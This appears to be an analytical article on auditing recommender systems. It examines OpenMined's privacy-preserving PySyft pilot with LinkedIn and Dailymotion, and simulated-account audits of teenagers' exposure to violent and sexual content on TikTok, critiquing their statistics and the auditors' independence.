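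With a simple rule, auditors can often tell in advance whether a query will pass, whereas under manual review they would have to persuade a reviewer. Suppose a video platform releases any figure that covers at least 100 viewers. An auditor could get the exposure rate for each age group with at least 100 members, but not for the 40 most exposed viewers. She could also get the rate for the most exposed 1 percent of 50,000 viewers, which is 500 people, however bad the result looked.

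Reviewers can consider the purpose of a query and may approve something useful that a crude rule would block. The *OpenMined* entry presents manual methods as a way for organisations to get comfortable with the technology, with automation providing "greater scale and flexibility over time". Scale matters because audits involve many small corrections. If an auditor needs 50 versions of a query and staff take two days to review each, the reviews alone take 100 days.

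Accounts of the pilot differ on which controls applied. The *OpenMined* entry describes queries at both companies as differentially private, with PySyft automatically enforcing a privacy budget. Wagh and colleagues, whose account is later and more detailed, describe such a budget only at LinkedIn, so Dailymotion probably did not apply one to every query.

### The LinkedIn study

LinkedIn gave the auditors, three in the United States and one in Britain, remote access to about 70 million rows of data on public posts. According to OpenDP, a project that develops tools for differential privacy, each row represented the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the auditors to query the data with OpenDP's software, and its data managers set the privacy budgets.

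The records covered 18 industry categories and included education level and exposure to job advertisements. The auditors wanted to know whether viewing activity differed between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected which job advertisements people saw.

Wagh and colleagues' main result is a comparison of LinkedIn posts with American employment. Technology, finance and law had two to three times the share of posts that their share of jobs would suggest, while manual work had less than its share. This does not show that their system can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", although they cite it as evidence, because software engineers may simply use LinkedIn more than bus drivers do. To find out whether the recommender favoured engineers, the auditors would need to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen, but their dataset contains only top-ranked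 posts.

The auditors also found a Gini coefficient of 0.31 ± 0.02 for LinkedIn's AI ranker and 0.28 ± 0.02 for its traditional one, with top-10% shares of 25 and 23 percent. The Gini margins overlap, so the AI ranker may not have concentrated recommendations any more than the traditional one did.

These figures are surprisingly low for a social network. Lazovich and colleagues found Gini coefficients above 0.95 when they measured how impressions on Twitter were spread over authors. LinkedIn may distribute content unusually evenly, but Wagh and colleagues do not state whether its coefficient describes posts, authors or something else, which could make a large difference. OpenMined says in its summary that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly "across users" than Dailymotion does, but Dailymotion's figure describes how recommendations are spread over videos, so it cannot support a claim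 about viewers.

Having only the top post would seriously limit an audit of sensitive content. In the attention model that Wu and colleagues used, with γ at 0.8, the top post gets only a fifth of the views in a long feed. If a recommender usually placed violent posts third or fourth, it would look almost free of violence in a dataset like LinkedIn's.

### When mock data mislead

Wagh and colleagues report that the LinkedIn auditors needed mock data to run their queries successfully, but that it also misled them. The mock dataset was smaller than the real one, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems on the real data, and the auditors had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests.

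Wagh and colleagues do not describe the individual errors, but an example shows how easily they could arise. Differentially private averages usually require a cap on how much each person can contribute. Suppose that 100 viewers in the mock data have about 10 sensitive impressions each and none has more than 20, so the auditor sets the cap at 20. In the real data, 95 viewers have two each and the other five have 162. The true average is also 10:

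(95 × 2 + 5 × 162) / 100 = 10

With the cap, each of the five heavily exposed viewers counts as having only 20:

(95 × 2 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 2.9

The auditor would report less than a third of the true average, and nothing in the result would reveal the error. The error would come entirely from viewers whose exposure exceeds the cap, who matter most to the audit. She could raise the cap, but that requires more noise, and each new attempt uses up some of the privacy budget.

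Better mock data would help. Wagh and colleagues mention using a snapshot of past records, which would keep the long tail but expose real people's records under looser privacy rules. It might be safer for the company to publish a few rough statistics about the real data, such as the median and the 99th percentile, and build artificial records to match. Auditors could then choose a sensible cap without using their budget to find one.

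### Querying the recommender itself

Logs record what happened to posts and viewers on the platform but don't separate the influences on them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) propose in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* that auditors instead query the part of the recommender that estimates how relevant an item is to each user.

The auditor gives the platform a piece of trial content and a list of users whose age, gender or race the auditor already knows. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user, adds noise to protect users' privacy, and returns the distribution of scores. The auditor then tests whether the scores differ between groups. The platform does not disclose its source code, training data or model.

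For example, an auditor could submit a clip of a street fight with a list of 10,000 teenage boys and 10,000 teenage girls. Much higher scores for the boys would mean that the recommender rates the clip as more relevant to them, even if none of them had seen it. The platform would not need to load gender data, because the auditor would supply it.

Imana and colleagues developed the idea after years of research on discrimination in online advertising. Researchers first found evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013, but they did not trace such bias to a platform's algorithm until 2019. In 2021, Imana and colleagues separated it from differences in job qualifications. Outside auditors had to rule out other explanations, such as competition from other advertisers and differences in how much people used the platform. With relevance scores, auditors can avoid much of this work. Imana and colleagues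 also point out that Twitter, even with internal data, could not identify the source of the bias it found in its own study of political posts. Many queries on impression logs would have the same problem.

The privacy protection is practical in the case they analyse, job advertisements. The noise it adds means that an audit needs about four times as many users for the same statistical confidence, and at most 6.34 times as many.

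However, a video can have a high relevance score for a 15-year-old who never sees it, because an age restriction blocks it or because it never reaches the ranking stage. The scores also depend on the clips that the auditor submits, and ten fight videos might not represent all the violent content on the platform. An auditor could use logs to find out whether boys see more violence than girls, then use relevance scores to investigate whether the ranking contributes to any gap. Imana and colleagues had not built their system with a platform, so its practical problems are less well known than PySyft's.

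### Who can refuse

Companies could refuse any question in these deployments, so Beers and Toner concede that technology alone may not be enough. They suggest that legislation could make companies accept important projects they would prefer to decline, and that the law should protect auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals.

Letting a company review every PySyft query is a large concession, because it lets the company decide which audits to permit. That is one of OpenMined's own objections to interfaces built by companies. Approving a script takes much less work than building a new interface, so PySyft makes it harder for a company to refuse an audit as too much work, but the company can still refuse because it dislikes the question.

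The pilot with Dailymotion and LinkedIn showed that companies can give outsiders useful answers without handing over their records. Both companies had volunteered, though, and LinkedIn's owner was helping to pay for the project, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what a company would do if it expected an embarrassing answer. The pilot supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the *OpenMined* entry, which presents it as proof that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

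Later projects have changed the approval process only slightly. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which the British government's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested a model in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment. Either side could block any computation, so the company kept its veto and the evaluator gained one. Agreement was easier because the model and the test questions were already public. OpenMined is developing ways for researchers to keep their code secret from the companies they audit. That would stop company staff from judging a query by what it might reveal, but the company would need some other assurance that the code was safe to run.

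The Christchurch initiative has been slower to expand. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as something participants would like to build in future phases. In March 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) gave the Christchurch Call Foundation a 24-month grant for its wider work against extremist content, which includes developing tools to counter algorithmic radicalisation.

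OpenMined's partnership with Reddit comes closest to removing a company's control over approval. *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports that dozens of researchers have joined and that OpenMined is working to set up an external review board of community members who would approve or reject data requests. The board was still being planned, and OpenMined was asking researchers how open the board's decisions should be and how to keep its members active.

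Even with such a board, the programme would not yet be a model for auditing unequal exposure. The projects OpenMined lists cover political discussion, health information, clinical trials, AI-generated content and the health of online communities. Most of them study what people post, which is less threatening to Reddit than a study of what its recommender shows users. A board could approve a question about teenagers' exposure to violent posts, but researchers could not answer it unless Reddit also supplied records of impressions and viewers' ages.

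## What the Dailymotion audit found

The Christchurch pilot's evidence on violent and sexual content comes from Dailymotion. The four outside researchers, Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, described their audit in a 2024 technical report, *AI transparency in practice*. The figures come from the summary of the audit's main results in Appendix A of *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, a 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues. All four auditors are co-authors.

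The auditors queried Dailymotion's 10 million recommendation records to extract each video's suggestiveness score, view count and a label for the algorithm that recommended it. They wanted to know whether three algorithms, which they called A, B and C, promoted suggestive videos at different rates, and how evenly the recommendations were spread across videos.

Wagh and colleagues do not state which dates or countries the records cover, or how Dailymotion selected them, which could affect the results. For example, if all the records came from one day, a big news story or football match could have made recommendations look unusually concentrated.

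### Which algorithms recommended suggestive videos

Algorithm A, the main recommender, handled 77 percent of traffic and recommended videos across the full range of suggestiveness scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos with scores below 0.5. Auditors using simulated accounts would have struggled to discover this, because viewers can't see a video's score or which algorithm recommended it.

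However, the range of an algorithm's recommendations doesn't show how often it recommends high-scoring videos. Algorithm A would cover the full range whether 1 percent or 30 percent of its recommendations went to videos with scores of 0.5 or more. Since B and C recommended no such videos, the rate for the whole platform would be about 0.8 percent in the first case and 23 percent in the second, assuming that "traffic" means recommendations. The auditors' first question was about rates, and the share of A's recommendations that went to these videos would have largely answered it.

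The published evidence for the cut-off is a set of contour plots, which show how common each combination of score and view count is. Such plots usually leave out sparse areas, so a few high-scoring videos from B or C might not appear. Wagh and colleagues write that B and C "exclusively" handled videos below 0.5, so the auditors may also have checked the records directly. A count of the exceptions, even if zero, would have been stronger evidence than a plot.

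Wagh and colleagues also do not give the formula that combines the violence and sexual-content signals, so it is unclear what a score of 0.5 means. Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1, and a video of a brutal street fight has 0.9 for violence and 0 for sexual content. If the score is the average, the video gets 0.45 and algorithms B and C can recommend it. If the score is the higher of the two signals, it gets 0.9 and they can't. Averaging would let B and C recommend the fight but not a music video with 0.5 for violence and 0.6 for sexual content, which many people would consider milder.

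The cut-off therefore does not show that B and C kept violent videos away from viewers. To find out, the auditors would have had to get separate scores for violence and sexual content, or watch a sample of videos that scored just below 0.5.

### The reason for the cut-off

Wagh and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects "intentional content segregation for brand safety or regulatory compliance". Brand safety means keeping advertisements away from material advertisers dislike.

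Videos recommended by B and C drop off sharply at about the same suggestiveness score, which looks more like a deliberate filter than a result of specialising in subjects such as sport or cookery. Specialisation would probably make videos gradually rarer as scores rose. The filter might rely on a separate label that Dailymotion's software attaches to videos scoring above 0.5, rather than on the score itself.

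The plots can't show why the company would want such a filter, though the reason matters for unequal exposure. A company trying to protect advertisers might filter only the recommendations shown next to advertisements, whoever is watching, while one trying to protect children would filter the recommendations that children see. Wagh and colleagues infer a reason but do not report asking Dailymotion's staff, who presumably knew it.

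The European Union's Digital Services Act requires Dailymotion to publish a statement about its recommender. The August 2025 statement lists "AI-generated metadata" among the factors that affect recommendations. That metadata might include the suggestiveness score, but the statement mentions neither the score nor a threshold, so the audit revealed something that Dailymotion's public disclosures did not.

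Algorithm A recommended videos with the highest scores, even though Dailymotion's stated rule is not to recommend restricted videos. One possible explanation is that moderators had not restricted those videos, since they do not necessarily restrict videos with high scores. Dailymotion could also have changed its practice between the end of the pilot in November 2023 and August 2025, or restricted videos could have been getting past the filter.

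An auditor could check this by counting how often each algorithm recommended restricted videos, if the records showed which videos were restricted at the time. Neither Wagh and colleagues nor Beers and Toner mention a field for this in the records. Even if Dailymotion followed its stated rule perfectly in 2023, the rule would not explain the difference between the algorithms, because it applies to all of the company's recommendation systems. B and C must have had some further restriction or a different supply of videos.

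### Did Dailymotion amplify suggestive videos?

Beers and Toner describe the result of the same audit differently. They write that the auditors studied the relationship between videos' suggestiveness scores and their amplification, and found that Dailymotion's algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content". They do not mention the cut-off that Wagh and colleagues describe, and Wagh and colleagues do not mention a finding about disproportionate amplification. Readers might conclude that the audit had cleared Dailymotion if they read only the first account, or that it had uncovered a hidden system for sorting videos if they read only the second.

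Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose that 5 percent of the videos on the platform are highly suggestive. If Algorithm A gives them 5 percent of its recommendations and the others give them none, they get 3.85 percent of all recommendations, which is less than their share of the catalogue:

0.77 × 5% + 0.23 × 0% = 3.85%

Algorithm A could give these videos up to 6.5 percent of its recommendations before their share of all recommendations exceeded 5 percent. At that point, a viewer who got every recommendation from A would see suggestive videos at a rate 30 percent above their share of the catalogue, yet an auditor who looked only at the platform's totals would find no disproportionate amplification. Beers and Toner write about "algorithms" in the plural, so the auditors may have tested each one separately, which would rule out this problem.

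The finding also depends on the baseline, which is not stated in either account. One possible baseline is suggestive videos' share of the catalogue, but many catalogue videos have hardly any viewers. Another is their share of what people watch when they choose for themselves, for example through search. If suggestive videos made up 5 percent of the catalogue and 2 percent of the videos people found through search, a recommender that gave them 4 percent of its recommendations would reduce exposure relative to the first baseline and double it relative to the second.

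The cut-off has better published support than the finding on amplification. Wagh and colleagues show the distribution of scores for each algorithm, whereas Beers and Toner give no figure for amplification, no margin of error and no definition of "highly suggestive". Their sentence is a reasonable short summary of a case study, but too vague to use as evidence that Dailymotion's recommender does not increase exposure to violent or sexual videos.

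### From algorithms to viewers

Neither account reports an exposure rate for any group of viewers, so the audit did not measure a group exposure gap. The data might not have allowed it, since the fields Beers and Toner list as examples all describe videos, not viewers. But the British government's *OpenMined* entry describes the data from the two platforms as a log of users' interactions that included personal information. If Dailymotion's records had ages or other details about viewers, the auditors could have proposed a comparison between groups.

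The differences between algorithms could create such a gap even if each algorithm treated everyone the same. Dailymotion says it uses several algorithms in different parts of its service, including the home feeds, the suggestions after each video and the search results. Wagh and colleagues do not specify whether A, B and C belong to different parts of the service. If the algorithms do, viewers' exposure depends partly on which parts they use.

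For example, suppose that 4 percent of Algorithm A's recommendations go to videos with scores of 0.5 or more, whoever is watching. If teenagers get 95 percent of their recommendations from A and adults get 60 percent, their exposure rates are:

teenagers: 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%

adults: 0.60 × 4% = 2.4%

The gap of 1.4 percentage points comes entirely from the mix of algorithms. Personalisation within Algorithm A could make it larger or smaller. To measure the effect of the mix, an auditor would need only the number of recommendations each group got from each algorithm, which reveals much less about individuals than their viewing histories do. With those counts, the auditors could have turned their most distinctive finding into a first estimate of unequal exposure.

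### Do the concentration figures fit together?

The auditors' second question was how concentrated each algorithm's recommendations were among videos. Algorithm A had a Gini coefficient of 0.68 ± 0.03, and the most recommended 10 percent of its videos got 75 percent of its recommendations. Algorithm B had a Gini coefficient of 0.44 ± 0.04, and its most recommended 10 percent got 48 percent. Wagh and colleagues give no concentration figures for Algorithm C.

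OpenMined presents the 75 percent as a figure for Dailymotion as a whole, but it describes only Algorithm A. Algorithm A accounted for 77 percent of the traffic, and 75 percent of that went to its top tenth of videos. If traffic means recommendations, the top tenth of videos across the platform must have received at least 58 percent or so, which could be lower than 75 percent. The exact share depends on how far the three algorithms favoured the same videos.

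Each top-10% share also limits what the matching Gini coefficient can be. If a top fraction p of the videos gets a share s of the recommendations, then:

G = (s − p) + p × s × G(top) + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × G(rest)

G(top) is the Gini coefficient among the top videos, and G(rest) is the Gini coefficient among all the others. The first term, s − p, is the inequality between the two sets of videos. It is also the lowest possible value of G, which occurs when all the top videos are tied and all the others are tied. For Algorithm A, p is 0.10 and s is 0.75, so:

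G = 0.65 + 0.075 × G(top) + 0.225 × G(rest)

The reported coefficient of 0.68 is only 0.03 above the minimum. If G(top) and G(rest) are equal, each must be 0.1, the Gini coefficient of a set in which half the videos got 80 recommendations each and the other half got 120. G(rest) could be at most about 0.13, even if all the top videos were tied. The average video in the top tenth got 27 times as many recommendations as the average video outside it, so there was a large gap between the two groups and little variation within either.

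Popularity on large platforms usually has a long tail, with a few hits far ahead of other popular videos. The Pareto and lognormal distributions are two standard models of such data. The table shows the Gini coefficient each model predicts from the top-10% share that Wagh and colleagues report.

| Algorithm | Top-10% share | Reported Gini | Lowest possible | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
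| Dailymotion A | 75% | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Dailymotion B | 48% | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| LinkedIn AI ranker | 25% | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| LinkedIn traditional | 23% | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

LinkedIn's coefficients are between the two predictions, but Dailymotion's two coefficients are below both, even at the top of their margins. This does not prove that Dailymotion's coefficients are wrong, since recommendations need not follow either model, but it needs an explanation.

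Most videos may have appeared only once in the records. If every video outside A's top tenth had exactly one recommendation, G(rest) would be 0, G(top) could be as high as 0.4, and the top videos would average 27 recommendations each. Even 0.4 is low for a set that should include the platform's biggest hits. Under the Pareto model, G(top) would be 0.78.

The auditors might also have calculated the Gini coefficient from grouped data. If they sorted the videos into ten equal bands and used only each band's total, they would have missed the inequality within bands. Under the Pareto model, this would reduce the coefficient from 0.78 to 0.72 for Algorithm A and from 0.52 to 0.49 for Algorithm B, just above the upper ends of the reported margins, 0.71 and 0.48. Grouping would make sense in a calculation with differential privacy, because noise distorts a few large totals less than many small counts.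 A cap on how many recommendations each video could contribute would have a similar effect if the auditors applied it to the Gini coefficient but not to the top-10% share.

Or one measure may be about views and the other about recommendations. The queries that Wagh and colleagues describe extracted view counts, while Beers and Toner write that the dataset gave each video's level of "recommendedness", which might be a rating on a short scale rather than a count.

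Grouping seems the most likely explanation because it would lower both algorithms' coefficients by about the right amount, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. The auditors could resolve this by publishing the share of recommendations that each tenth of the videos received. Whatever the explanation, Algorithm A probably concentrated recommendations more than Algorithm B, since both measures indicate this and the difference is large. The exact coefficients are less reliable, and the true coefficient for A may well be above 0.68.

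The concentration figures also do not show how often suggestive videos were among the most recommended. Suppose that 5 percent of Algorithm A's videos have scores of 0.5 or more, and that each gets the average number of recommendations for its group, either the top tenth or the rest. These videos would receive 1.4 percent of A's recommendations if they were all outside the top tenth and 37.5 percent if they were all in it, but the Gini coefficient and top-10% share would be the same in both cases. The auditors had both the scores and the measure of concentration, so they could have reported the suggestive share of the top tenth.

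### Which results had added noise?

Accounts differ on whether the audit used differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, but they also call its Gini coefficient differentially private. The *OpenMined* entry lists a requirement that "all results returned to the external researcher are differentially private".

These statements are mostly consistent if Dailymotion did not require differential privacy but the auditors used it anyway for the Gini coefficient, perhaps because they had already written the code for LinkedIn. The entry's requirement would then describe how OpenMined designed the system, not what happened to every result.

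The plots of suggestiveness scores are weak evidence that Dailymotion released the results for algorithms B and C after manual review alone, without added noise. The plots have a clean edge at 0.5, but random noise would normally produce some false counts above that score unless the auditors removed small values afterwards.

Readers can't interpret the margins without knowing which results had noise. Wagh and colleagues do not explain what "± 0.03" measures or give a value for ε, the strength of the privacy limit. With millions of records, ordinary sampling error would probably be much smaller than 0.03, so the margin may mostly reflect noise. But the margin would not cover a systematic error from grouping or capping the data, because that would shift every repetition of the calculation in the same direction.

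### How independent were the auditors?

Wagh and colleagues call the auditors "four independent researchers", and OpenMined calls them "independent external researchers", but the 2025 paper lists all four as affiliated with OpenMined. Their 2025 affiliations don't establish where they worked in 2023, but other evidence connects at least three of them to OpenMined before or during the pilot.

Buckley's case is the clearest. He was a member of OpenMined's policy team when it published an interview with him (OpenMined, 2024). In it, he named the Christchurch initiative as his first project there and said that he "acted as an external researcher". He had previously worked on privacy technologies at the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

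Bhatia's connection goes back further, to before the initiative began. An employee interviewed by OpenMined (2022) called her a "fellow team member at OpenMined" that March. The University of Oxford's *Ruchi Bhatia* page lists her previous role as OpenMined's Leader of Data Science but gives no dates.

When OpenMined (2023) interviewed Bandy in May, he was also finishing a doctorate at Northwestern University and about to become an assistant professor at Transylvania University. The same page lists him among the "core team members" who mentored contributors to PySyft, the software the auditors used. He also co-wrote OpenMined's article on how to audit other people's AI models, published that June.

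Chen may have been the exception. A profile from a Singapore conference, SCAI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023), describes him as the owner of Responsible AI LLC and does not mention OpenMined. But the profile dates from December, a few weeks after the pilot ended, and he could still have worked for OpenMined as a contractor.

The auditors were therefore external to Dailymotion, but most were not independent of the organisation whose software they were testing. None of these sources connects them to Dailymotion, so there is little reason to suspect that they favoured the company. Their ties matter more for claims about the software. Wagh and colleagues cite the audit as a demonstration of their system's "practical viability", but people who already knew PySyft and its developers would probably have found it easier to use than most outside auditors. According to the *OpenMined* entry, PySyft was not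 yet ready at the time for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

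## The case for auditing without the platform's permission

Dailymotion could have refused any of its auditors' queries, and the auditors could use only the records it had loaded. Auditors who work from what a platform displays don't need its approval. They choose the question, decide what counts as harmful and publish when they are ready.

These freedoms matter a great deal for sensitive content. To learn what teenagers see, an auditor can register an account as a 13-year-old and watch what the platform recommends. She can label violence and sexual content separately instead of relying on a score that combines them, like Dailymotion's. Since she doesn't submit a query to the company, it can't adjust the feed beforehand or delay the result.

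Outsiders can also audit companies that would never volunteer. Meta, Google and TikTok did not join the Christchurch initiative, but researchers have tested Instagram, YouTube and TikTok anyway. If auditors relied only on queries that companies approved, most of their evidence would come from companies that expected to do well.

### How simulated accounts work

To compare two groups of viewers, an auditor registers accounts that differ in one respect, such as date of birth, and keeps the language, location and device the same. A program opens the feed, plays each video for a set time, scrolls to the next and records everything the platform serves. People or AI models then label the videos, and the auditor calculates an exposure rate for each group.

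Even identical accounts get different videos, so auditors need to know how much variation to expect by chance. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) paired control accounts with accounts that differed in one way, such as location or how long they watched. They also ran pairs in which both accounts behaved identically, and used the differences between those accounts' feeds to measure the chance variation. Every account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

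An auditor can vary several user characteristics at once. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) reuses data from a 2023 experiment on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with three kinds of young user: an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a 16-year-old with mental health problems. Each was either male or female and either Black or white, which made 12 conditions. A company that holds no data on race could not have made the racial comparison from its logs.

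The auditor also has to decide how the accounts behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, surveyed 683 Chinese teenagers before testing the video apps Douyin and Kwai. Some of their test accounts only watched videos. Others began by liking 10 to 20 ordinary videos and following 30 to 50 typical creators, as many of the teenagers did. The program in *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) runs on TikTok's phone app and learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping, bring more videos on a chosen topic. Its account received twice as much negative mental health content as a control account. Such a test measures how easily a viewer can steer the feed rather than what a typical viewer sees.

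Because the auditor controls the accounts, she can attribute a consistent gap in what they are shown to the characteristic she varied. But she does not learn how many real viewers resemble those accounts. Simulated accounts have no friends and usually little history. The ones in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, each had a single interest, unlike most adolescents. An account registered as 13 also represents only the 13-year-olds who gave their real age.

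The platform may also treat the accounts differently than the auditor assumes. When Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on their own accounts, they found that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of their tests. Without those records, they might have concluded that real users' likes have little effect.

### TikTok in France, Italy and Sweden

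Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared what TikTok showed viewers of different ages in three countries. They set up three accounts for each combination of country and age (13, 16, 19 and 40), 36 in all, and routed each account's traffic through servers in its assigned country.

The accounts first scrolled passively for five days per country, between December 30, 2025 and January 11, 2026. In April they scrolled again, searched for harm-related words in the local language, such as those for "blood", "nudity" and "casino", and then resumed scrolling. The two rounds produced 36,971 different videos.

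This was too many for people to label. Saffari and Pierri therefore had two native speakers per country label 300 videos, and tested four AI models against them. The best was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it had eight still frames from the video along with the caption and a transcript. It agreed with the people on 218 of 290 videos, or 75 percent. But two labellers who flagged videos at random, as often as these did, would agree on 57 percent. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

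κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The native speakers' kappa was only 0.54 before they discussed their differences, so people find these judgments hard too. The model then labelled about a tenth of the videos, plus some extra ones from the April scrolling, for roughly $50.

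The table gives the percentage of videos the model judged harmful. "Restricted" is the part of the winter rate that comes from material TikTok allows for adults but restricts for minors: sexually suggestive videos, nudity, graphic content, gambling, alcohol, tobacco, and drugs.

| Country and age | Winter scrolling | Of which restricted | April, before searching | April, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
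| France, 13 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 9.5 | 41.5 |
| France, 16 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 18.9 | 49.2 |
| France, 19 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 50.4 |
| France, 40 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 21.8 | 55.6 |
| Italy, 13 | 27.9 | 17.2 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| Italy, 16 | 43.0 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 45.7 |
| Italy, 19 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 6.9 | 50.4 |
| Italy, 40 | 37.2 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 49.2 |
| Sweden, 13 | 23.7 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 36.7 |
| Sweden, 16 | 35.7 | 21.1 | 16.8 | 37.3 |
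| Sweden, 19 | 38.4 | 27.8 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Sweden, 40 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 11.1 | 43.7 |

In the winter, Italy had the highest rate of harmful material at every age. The 13-year-olds saw less of it than older viewers in Italy and Sweden, while age made almost no difference in France. The difference in Italy and Sweden came from restricted material, which suggests that TikTok held some of it back from the youngest accounts. Even so, about one in six videos that Italian 13-year-olds received was in a restricted category. TikTok did not give the youngest accounts the same protection from material that it bans for everyone, such as hate speech and harassment. Swedish 13-year-olds had the highest rate of banned material, at 15.1 percent.

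Most of the difference between countries came from sexual content. Sexually suggestive videos made up 23.8 percent of all videos shown to the Italian accounts in the winter, compared with 15.8 percent in Sweden and 12.2 percent in France. Graphic videos were much rarer. Of the 1,591 videos from both rounds that the model flagged in at least one of two formats, 623 were sexually suggestive, 60 showed nudity and 145 were graphic. The published age breakdown combines these categories with gambling, alcohol and drugs, so it can't show whether exposure to violence rises with age as well.

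The model was also poor at telling categories apart. Its main category matched the native speakers' for only 15 of the 52 videos that both labelled harmful, though many of the mismatches were between similar categories, such as nudity and suggestive content. Google's safety filter also blocked the model from processing about 1 percent of the videos. Among the blocked videos that Saffari and Pierri could trace to a search, the rate was highest for nudity, so the figures for sexual content are probably a little low.

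Italian accounts had the highest share of flagged videos because of videos that circulated only in Italy. The model flagged 41.7 percent of the videos that appeared only on Italian accounts, compared with 19.2 percent of those that also appeared in another country, which was no higher than elsewhere. Italians might upload more suggestive videos, or TikTok might moderate them less strictly, and an outsider can't tell which. A shortage of moderators doesn't by itself explain the difference, because TikTok had about 98 for Swedish and 396 for Italian.

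### Searching, and a reversal in April

Between 35 and 56 percent of the April search results were harmful, and the feed returned to roughly its earlier level afterwards. Some harmful results were to be expected from search terms like "nudity", so the comparison between ages is more informative. Restricted material made up 24 to 35 percent of the 13-year-olds' search results. Their share was within two percentage points of the 40-year-olds' in Italy and Sweden, and about ten points lower in France. TikTok showed the accounts no visible warning or block. Its search seems to have had a much weaker age filter than its feed, although every account used the same 21 search terms, which may have made their results more alike.

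The April scrolling rates make it hard to draw any conclusion about age. In the winter, the Italian 19-year-olds had a higher rate than the 13-year-olds, 48.6 percent against 27.9 percent. In April the order reversed, with 6.9 percent for the 19-year-olds and 44.2 percent for the 13-year-olds. Each April figure is based on only about 100 videos, but sampling error can't explain a reversal of this size. Saffari and Pierri write that Italy's lead holds in both rounds, but for scrolling before a search, it held in April only at ages 13 and 16.

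The study's design may partly explain why the age gap reversed between the two periods. From the second day in April, the accounts had already searched for harmful material on previous days, so "before searching" is not a clean baseline. The researchers could not trace the winter videos to individual accounts, so one unusual account out of three might have produced much of the 48.6 percent. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tested in Italy only in winter would have reported the opposite age gap from one who tested only in April.

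### The correction at age 40

The model's mistakes differed between countries, so Saffari and Pierri also calculated corrected rates. They used the model's precision (the share of flagged videos that were really harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful videos that it flagged):

corrected rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

In France, precision was 0.50 and recall was 0.33, so the correction multiplies the rate by 1.5. The multipliers are 1.34 for Italy and 1.21 for Sweden.

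Saffari and Pierri applied the multipliers to rates that pooled scrolling and searching. Italy still had the highest rate at ages 13, 16 and 19, but at age 40 the corrected rates were about 49 percent for France, 38 percent for Italy and 33 percent for Sweden. They say the correction moved France ahead of Italy. But dividing the corrected rates by the multipliers gives about 33 percent for France and 28 percent for Italy, so France seems to have been ahead before the correction.

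Pooled rates also depend on how many search results they include. For the winter scrolling alone, the same correction gives 40-year-olds a rate of about 50 percent in Italy and 34 percent in France, so Italy's rate is still higher. For 13-year-olds, the rate is about 37 percent in both countries. These corrections are rough because they rely on fewer than 100 hand-labelled videos per country. They also can't change the order of ages within a country, because every age has the same multiplier.

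### Do teenagers see more harmful videos than adults?

Two earlier audits had different results. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reported minimal differences between accounts registered as 13 and accounts just over 18. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* compared ages 13 and 18 on three platforms and found that the younger accounts usually got more harmful videos. The table compares passive scrolling on TikTok in the three audits.

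| Audit | Accounts per age | Time on each video | Who labelled the videos | Harmful, age 13 | Harmful, age 18 or 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saffari and Pierri, Italy, winter | 3 | under a second | model, from frames and text | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Xue and colleagues, Italy | 10 | 10–20 seconds | model, from descriptions only | 2.3% (median) | 3.4% (median) |
| *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* | 1 | 20 seconds | people | 7.8% | 5.7% |

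The sample probably doesn't explain the difference between the first two audits. Both took place in Italy and used nearly the same list of harms and the same Italian search terms, and Pierri worked on both.

The labels are a better explanation. In the audit by Xue and colleagues, GPT-4o judged videos by their written descriptions alone. When three Italian speakers watched 100 of the videos, they judged 26 of the 50 from adult accounts harmful, compared with 15 of the 50 from youth accounts. If the videos were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 20. The hand labels therefore contradict the paper's main finding. They are not conclusive for passive scrolling, because half of the 100 videos came from searches by one adult and one youth account.

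Tests by Saffari and Pierri show how labelling videos from text alone can hide a gap between groups. Given only captions and transcripts, Gemini found 34 percent of the harmful videos, and the smaller model GPT-4o-mini found 13 percent. If a model finds 13 percent of the harmful videos in both groups, true rates of 52 and 30 percent would be measured as about 7 and 4 percent, and false alarms would make the remaining gap harder to detect.

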